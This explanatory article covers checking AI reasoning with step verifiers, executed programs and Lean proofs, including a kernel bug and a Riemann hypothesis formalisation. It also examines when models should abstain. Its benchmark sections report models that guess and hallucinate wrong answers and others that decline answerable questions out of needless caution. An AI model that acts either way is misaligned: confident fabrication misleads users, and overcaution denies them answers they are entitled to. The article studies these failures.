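Labelling steps by hand is expensive. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) instead had a model finish the solution several times from each step, and labelled the step by whether those attempts reached the right answer. This method would pass the faulty last step of LaMDA's penguin solution, because that step happens to give the right answer, 12. It could also fail a correct step in a hard problem if the model seldom reaches the right answer from there.

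Verifiers also do worse on problems unlike those they were trained on. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition and olympiad problems. Verifiers trained on easier mathematics generalised poorly, and general language models asked to criticise the solutions did better.

Even a good verifier becomes unreliable when the cases it is meant to find are rare, as with o3's flags in METR's test. If only one solution in 1,000 is right and the verifier accepts 2% of wrong solutions, then out of every 1,000 it will accept about 20 wrong solutions and at most one right one.

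### Programs that run

A model can also write its reasoning as code and leave the calculation to a computer. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *PAL* with Codex, an early OpenAI model. Codex solved 72.0% of GSM8K problems by writing programs and 65.6% with an ordinary chain of thought. When they put much larger numbers into the problems, Codex still solved about 61% with programs, but little more than 20% with a chain of thought. This fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that external solvers execute a plan better than models do.

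Running the code removes arithmetic mistakes but not mistakes in translating the problem. Take this one: a train ticket costs 20% more than it did last year, and it now costs £60. What did it cost last year? A model might write:

```
price_now = 60
increase = 0.20
last_year = price_now * (1 - increase)
print(last_year)
```

The program runs without error but prints the wrong answer, 48.0, which is what the ticket would cost if its current price fell by 20%. The rise was 20% of last year's price, so last year's price was 60 / 1.2, or £50.

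Rerunning the program would give 48 every time. A better test is to put the answer back into the problem. Adding 20% to £48 gives £57.60, not £60. The user can also try a case with a known answer. If a price rose from £100 to £120, the program should turn 120 into 100, but it gives 96. Asking the model to write the test is less reliable, because it may misread the problem the same way again.

### What Lean checks

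Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, use a simple theorem as an example: x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Here is one way to prove it in Lean, using Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for the language:

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : x ≥ -1) : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 ≥ 0 := by
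  have factored : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [factored]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The first line is the statement, and the rest is the proof. The second line factorises the expression, and the command `ring` proves that the two sides are equal. The last line uses the fact that a square times a non-negative number is non-negative.

Bastounis and colleagues also give a faulty proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. If the second line used that factorisation, `ring` would fail and Lean would reject the file.

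Commands such as `ring` only construct proofs. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks every inference (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). As long as the kernel works properly, a mistake in `ring` can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. Readers therefore don't have to trust the person or model that wrote the proof.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He wrote it with Anthropic's model Claude, and it came as 17 million lines of Lean. No one could have read that much code in a day, but according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a day was enough to establish that the proof is correct. They checked four things:

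| Requirement | How the communities checked it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is right | It is Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code proves that exact statement | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Every inference is valid | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof |

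The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that couldn't run any code. Lean files can contain programs, and a malicious one could interfere with the check.

Someone also has to check the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. An author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. This is easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which include the axiom of choice.

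The proof has 175,187 files, but two contain the whole claim, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*. A person who wants to know what Alpöge proved can read those two and the definitions they use. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make this proof work.

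### Errors in the checker

The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof did not refute the conjecture. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check part of certain definitions, which made it possible to prove any statement, true or false. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the bug report.

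The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) cited this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers, and said its author knew of no case of one catching an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This shows that a second checker can help, but not how often it would in ordinary use, since people had gone looking for those mistakes.

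Under Breitner's supervision, Claude has since written a checker called con-leche and a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), a fault in the compiler or other supporting software could still cause an error, so Breitner made a second version in another programming language. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

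Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. After these changes, the formal statement is probably more likely to be wrong than the kernel.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean and mathematics, gives this example:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

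The Lean statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though no proof of it would compile.

A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because it can be proved. Suppose someone tries to repair the example by requiring a to be positive, but types a < 0 instead of a > 0. No natural number is below 0, so the statement applies to no numbers and has a one-line proof. Lean would accept the proof, and only someone who read the statement would notice the mistake.

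Reading the formal statement can take a lot of work. Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Understanding the theorem's statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most important ones, and considered the proof itself the best evidence that the statement was right. That makes sense for a complete list, because a wrong definition of one group would probably leave a gap and make the theorem false. A proof wouldn't give the same assurance about a statement that might be too weak, because a weak statement can still be true.

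Measured error rates for translation into formal language vary widely, and most come from older models. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang and colleagues found that a model translated 25.3% of competition problems perfectly into Isabelle, a language similar to Lean. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh tested systems on both translating and proving a widely used set of competition problems. A system received credit only if its formal proof matched the original problem.

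The best combination of models succeeded on about 36% of the problems. Earlier work had reported success rates of 97% for translation and 69% for proof, which would give 67% if the two kinds of failure were independent. Much of the shortfall arose because the benchmark's formal and informal versions differed for more than half of the problems. After the researchers corrected these mismatches, the best result rose to 70%. Current models probably translate better, but a statement still needs checking, even if it comes from an established benchmark.

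### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and about 45% of them came with Lean code. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

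None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, as Xena notes. That alone is very weak evidence that the formalised papers are safer, because a single error caused all three withdrawals and a manuscript picked at random would have had a 55% chance of lacking Lean code. A better reason to think they are safer is that a sign error that breaks a proof also stops it from compiling in Lean, just as the wrong factorisation would. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own earlier warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

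But Lean code doesn't always cover a paper's main result. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, Xena counts about 38, or 13%, for which the code doesn't even state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, so these are gaps in coverage more than translation errors. Still, a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that its main theorem had been checked.

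Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the faulty factorisation and asked it to write that argument in Lean. It instead returned a correct proof with the right factorisation, although the argument they had submitted was invalid.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One bound in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result uses five and is therefore weaker. They argue that Lean establishes the theorem but not each argument in the accompanying text, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

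This matters less to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a bound from the paper has to check it separately or use the version in the Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate all mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is in general harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. Their result concerns the worst case and doesn't estimate how often translations of real papers fail.

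### Outside mathematics and software

Formal checks work elsewhere to the extent that someone can state the question exactly. A program can check that a timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once, or that a customer returned a coat within 30 days. If the deadline is "within a reasonable time", someone has to decide how long that is before a program can apply it.

Step verifiers apply most widely because they can score prose on any subject. But they need examples in which someone has reliably marked the steps as right or wrong, and these are harder to get in history or medicine than in school mathematics.

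A formal proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises, so someone still has to check by observation whether the premises are true of the world. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, is about equations that treat a fluid as continuous. Real water is made of molecules, and at small enough scales the equations no longer describe it, so the proof doesn't show that anything in a glass of water can become infinite.

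## When should a model decline to answer, and how well do models do it?

A model should decline to answer when its chance of being right is too low to justify the harm a mistake could do. Some leading models now do this well on factual questions, but others still guess too often, and some decline questions they could have answered. Declining is one form of abstention, along with naming what information is missing or asking for it.

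### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model with probability p of being right will score, on average,

p − L(1 − p)

if it answers. This is above zero only when p is greater than

t = L / (1 + L)

which is the correctness threshold. If a mistake costs three times what a right answer gains, L is 3 and the threshold is 75%. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 by answering, so it should abstain. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess that might be right is better than abstaining.

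The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the answer is for. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

To apply the rule, a model needs calibrated confidence, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a model that gets 68% of questions right and reports 68% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

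### Coverage and error rate

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers. Suppose a calibrated model faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 70% on another 30 and 30% on the last 30. These are its expected results if it answers only above a certain confidence:

| Answers when confidence is | Coverage | Share of answers that are wrong | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
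|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 100% | 32% | 68 | 36 | −28 |
| At least 70% | 70% | 16% | 59 | 48 | 26 |
| At least 95% | 40% | 5% | 38 | 36 | 32 |

Each policy is best under one of the three penalties. Cutting the error rate from 32% to 5% means giving up 30 right answers, which is worthwhile only if mistakes are heavily penalized. A low error rate also means little without the coverage, since a model can achieve one by answering very few questions.

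### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks report accuracy, which sets the penalty for a wrong answer to zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it has no information about. It has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point if it guesses and no chance if it answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even that one may rate "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

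Two OpenAI models show how misleading accuracy can be. Kalai and colleagues tested them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Although o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, it also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt said that mistakes carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got slightly more right than o4-mini, 21.8% against 20.2%.

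The paper also explains why models have so many gaps in their knowledge. In a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, it proves that a calibrated model, after only its initial training, will be wrong at least about as often as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to abstain on such facts, but accuracy scores discourage abstaining.

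### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test will score mistakes. The model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, and testers could check whether it does.

In a February 2026 test of this on SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more when the stated penalty was higher. But all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered. A score below zero means that the share of given answers that were right was below the threshold, which is 75% at a penalty of 3 and 90% at a penalty of 9.

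The researchers also tested a simple remedy in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. The table shows the effect when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The coverage and error rates are calculated from the reported scores.

| Model | Coverage | Share of answers that are wrong | Accuracy over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% → 70% | 28% → 13% | 71% → 61% |
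| GPT-5 | 93% → 56% | 47% → 25% | 49% → 42% |
| Grok 4 | 96% → 51% | 49% → 29% | 49% → 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% → 54% | 45% → 37% | 37% → 34% |

The remedy made every model's answers more reliable, yet every model would have dropped on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 for mistakes, the remedy raised all four scores. It also raised accuracy slightly when the prompt said that mistakes carried no penalty, but abstention can't explain that gain, because the model there picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

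Smaller models may not use the stated penalty at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 short factual questions. The prompt gave the threshold, and half of the prompts also had a line telling the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates:

| Prompt | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
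|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Scoring rule and the extra line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the line that mentioned abstaining raised abstention by about 70 points, while changing the threshold had little effect. Without that line, one model contradicted itself on 40% of the questions, answering at a stricter threshold after declining at a looser one. The threshold barely affected the models' decisions even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was right. A model may therefore abstain often only because the prompt mentioned abstaining.

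### Questions that nobody could answer

Some questions have no right answer as asked, however much the model knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without saying what the dog weighs. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and includes over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some leave out necessary information, as the dog owner does, while others rest on false premises, ask for opinions or have no known answer.

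Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science. When one of them was allowed to reason longer, it answered more of the solvable problems correctly, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. As with false premises, doubts in the models' reasoning were often missing from the final answer.

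Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards only correct answers to solvable problems. In one family of models whose developers had published every stage of training, abstention fell at the stage that used such rewards. Model size made almost no difference, but a prompt that described when to abstain helped and caused little needless abstention. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 24% may not apply to current ones. Also, the model used to identify abstentions was right only 88% of the time.

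A question can be worded as though it has an answer when it doesn't. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, invented more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Six small open models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether such a thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Average failure rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. But models that abstained more on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of the lower failure rates probably reflect general caution.

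People seem to handle unanswerable questions more efficiently than reasoning models do. Tsvilodub and colleagues recruited 126 people and analysed the answers of the 83 who passed an attention check. Participants spotted unanswerable questions more often than chance, though less reliably than they recognised answerable ones, and took about as long on both. All the reasoning models tested were worse than people at abstaining. Their traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, even though the models usually detected the missing information early. Each participant answered only six questions, so the human results are a rough guide.

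### Training models to abstain

To train models to stop once they find a gap, Tsvilodub and colleagues used this reward:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n

Here a is 1 if the model answers correctly or rightly abstains and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model first mentions the missing information in sentence 5. It scores 1 if it stops there and abstains, 0.625 if it abstains after 20 sentences in total, and 0.125 if it guesses after 20 sentences instead.

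The paper's summary gives an average improvement in abstention of 14.7%, while its results section reports a 17.5-point rise in the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained. A simpler reward, for right responses alone, also increased abstention and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 2 points, compared with 3 for the full reward. The clearest benefit of the extra term is therefore shorter traces.

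A more general approach is to give a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a value c between 0 and 1 for abstaining. The model then does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above c. But when Arora, Liu and colleagues used this reward in ordinary training with c at 0.4, a small model ended up abstaining on every training problem (*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, 2026).

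This can happen because a model that solves fewer than 40% of the problems earns more by always abstaining than by always trying. Training then makes attempts rarer, and a model that almost never attempts a problem gets almost no feedback on how to solve one. Arora and colleagues therefore trained models to maximise

(1 − c) log P(right) + c log P(not wrong)

The logarithm falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, so the pressure to attempt problems doesn't fade when attempts become rare.

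Researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, using prompts that ranged from telling it always to attempt an answer to telling it to avoid guesses. On AIME competition problems, switching from the boldest prompt to the most cautious one cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. That is a large improvement for a small loss, but the model still answered too often. The most cautious prompt corresponded to a confidence threshold of 80% (c = 0.8), yet at most two thirds of the answers the model gave under it were right. This limit follows from the error rates, since the model could have got at most 20.9% of the problems right with the boldest prompt and therefore at most 17.8% with the most cautious one.

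This method solved more problems, with a lower error rate, than training a model to state its confidence and having it abstain when that confidence was below a cut-off. The skill also carried over partly from mathematics to *AbstentionBench*, where more cautious prompts led to better decisions about when to abstain.

An agent may have to decide many times whether to continue, and *AgentAbstain* notes that agents often can't undo a harmful action by correcting themselves later. Arora and colleagues tested this kind of decision with Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game. Rewarding the model for avoiding mines, even if it didn't finish the game, reduced losses from 17.0% to 6.0% of games and raised wins from 67.4% to 77.4%. Caution can therefore increase successes when safe moves leave more chances to win.

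### How well the leading models do

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. In late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced *AA-Omniscience* a year earlier, the best score was 4.8 and only three models were above zero. The newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the actual improvement is larger than the scores show.

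The order of the models depends on the penalty. The published figures imply these approximate results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at declining questions it would get wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score would stay above zero even with a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer.

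Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. This is easy to misread, since a model that gets 99% of the questions right has a hallucination rate of 100% if it answers the last 1% wrong instead of abstaining. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three by net score, so it can't have got more than about 48% of the questions right.

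Some overall rankings now account for abstention. The general index described by Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on these questions and 5% to avoiding hallucination. If the hallucination component is 100% minus the hallucination rate, guessing would raise the index score of a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results only when its chance of being right was above about 58%.

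### The cost of needless abstention

A model can also score lower by declining questions it would probably have answered correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining scores 0, a model with a 95% chance of being right gives up an average of 0.8 points by declining.

*EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark in which agents answer questions from satellite images, found large differences between current models. Each model made 123 attempts at questions that required it to recognise something on a map. The counts below are inferred from the reported percentages.

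| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 88 | 25 | 10 | 63 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 27 | 11 | 58 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61 | 5 | 57 | 56 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 1 | 72 | 49 | 47 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 35 | 6 | 82 | 29 | 17 |

GPT-6 Astra was almost never wrong, but it gave far fewer right answers than GPT-6 Sol. It would be the better choice only if the penalty for a mistake were more than about 1.6 times the credit for a right answer. GPT-6.1 Terra did worse than GPT-6.1 Sol whatever the penalty for mistakes, because it abstained more and still made more of them. The three models that abstained most seem to have stopped early on recognition questions. They typically made two or three tool calls before abstaining, mostly without looking at an image, and five to ten before answering.

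A benchmark has to test both whether models answer when they should abstain and whether they abstain when they should answer, because a model that always abstained would get a perfect score on unanswerable questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gives models each multiple-choice question in two versions. One includes the right answer, and the other replaces it with another wrong option, so that abstaining is the only correct response. A model is too cautious if it abstains on both versions and too bold if it picks an option in both.

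### Deciding from stated confidence

Software can also make the decision by asking the model for its confidence and withholding answers below a threshold. The confidence a model states is often too high to use directly. In Moon's experiment, it was nearly always close to the maximum. A better signal was the probability the model gave to "yes" when it was shown its own answer in a new conversation and asked whether the answer was correct.

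That probability still needs correcting on questions with known answers. If only 60% of the answers with a score of 95% are right, the software replaces 95% with 60%. After this correction, at a threshold of 50%, the models answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. At 75%, they answered 17% and got 82% of those right, and at 90%, they answered 4% and got 89% of those right. For one model at a threshold of 75%, using the uncorrected scores was far worse than never answering. Correcting them with 100 questions with known answers made the result only slightly worse than never answering, and using 200 made it slightly better.

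The correction may not carry over to other questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the models answered 29% of the questions at a 75% threshold and again did worse than if they had never answered.

### Deciding from agreement between answers

If a model is guessing, it will often give different answers when asked the same question again. OpenAI asked a chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. But a model can also make the same mistake every time, which is why 13% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers on SimpleQA were still wrong after the agreement check.

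Agreement between repeated answers is a particularly poor guide when a model ignores the documents it has been given and answers from memory. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to name the head of Procter & Gamble from passages that don't identify that person. The model may give the same name every time because it remembers it. The paper's method replaces the names in the question and passages with invented ones, asks again, and translates the answer back into the original names. An answer taken from the passages should change with the names. The method makes three altered versions and declines to answer unless at least two give the original answer.

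These are GPT-5.1's abstention rates with four methods:

| Method | Passages support an answer (HotpotQA) | Passages don't support an answer (FaithEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Check agreement between samples | 1.1% | 16.4% |
| Judge whether the passages are sufficient | 14.3% | 70.7% |
| Replace the names | 0.3% | 70.1% |

Replacing the names caught about as many unsupported questions as judging the passages did, and led to declining to answer needlessly much less often. This method works only for questions built around names or similar details that software can swap.

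### Conformal methods

A conformal method chooses the confidence threshold so that wrong answers stay below a set rate. Suppose the limit is 5% and a developer has 999 questions with known answers. The model answers them all and gives each answer a confidence score. The developer ranks the wrong answers from most to least confident and uses the 50th score as the threshold. The model then answers a new question only if its answer scores above the threshold.

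If the new question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any place among the 1,000. Its answer can be both wrong and above the cut-off only if it is among the 50 most confident wrong answers in the whole set, which has a probability of at most 50/1,000, or 5%. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues that applies conformal abstention to language models.

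The guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidence. If the scores are poor, the model abstains more. But the 5% is a share of all questions, so if the model answers only one question in ten, half of its answers could be wrong. It is also an average, so the error rate could be much higher on one subject. The guarantee no longer holds if the new questions come from a different source, or if someone changes the model or prompt without setting the cut-off again. Moon's method wasn't conformal, but it failed on a second set of questions, which shows the effect that a change of questions can have.

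### Checking an abstention

A single "I don't know" is hard to check because it contains no answer to test. The reader can make the model guess, but a wrong guess doesn't prove that the model was right to abstain, since a model with an 80% chance of being right is still wrong one time in five.

A tester can give a model many questions with known answers, make it answer the ones it declined, and count how many it gets right. With 200 declined questions, the standard error of the share it gets right is at most 3.5 percentage points. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA provide a rough version of this test. When the prompt told it to guess, its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, so its abstentions were justified on average at a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer.

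A model's average chance of being right on the questions it declines can hide needless abstentions. Suppose a model should answer when its chance of being right is above 75%, but it declines 100 questions on which it has a 90% chance and 100 on which it has a 10% chance. The average is 50%, so all 200 abstentions look reasonable, even though the model should have answered the first 100. Grouping the questions by confidence or subject can reveal such mistakes.

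A single abstention is easier to check if the response includes what information is missing. If the missing information is the dog's weight, the owner can reread the question and see that it isn't there.
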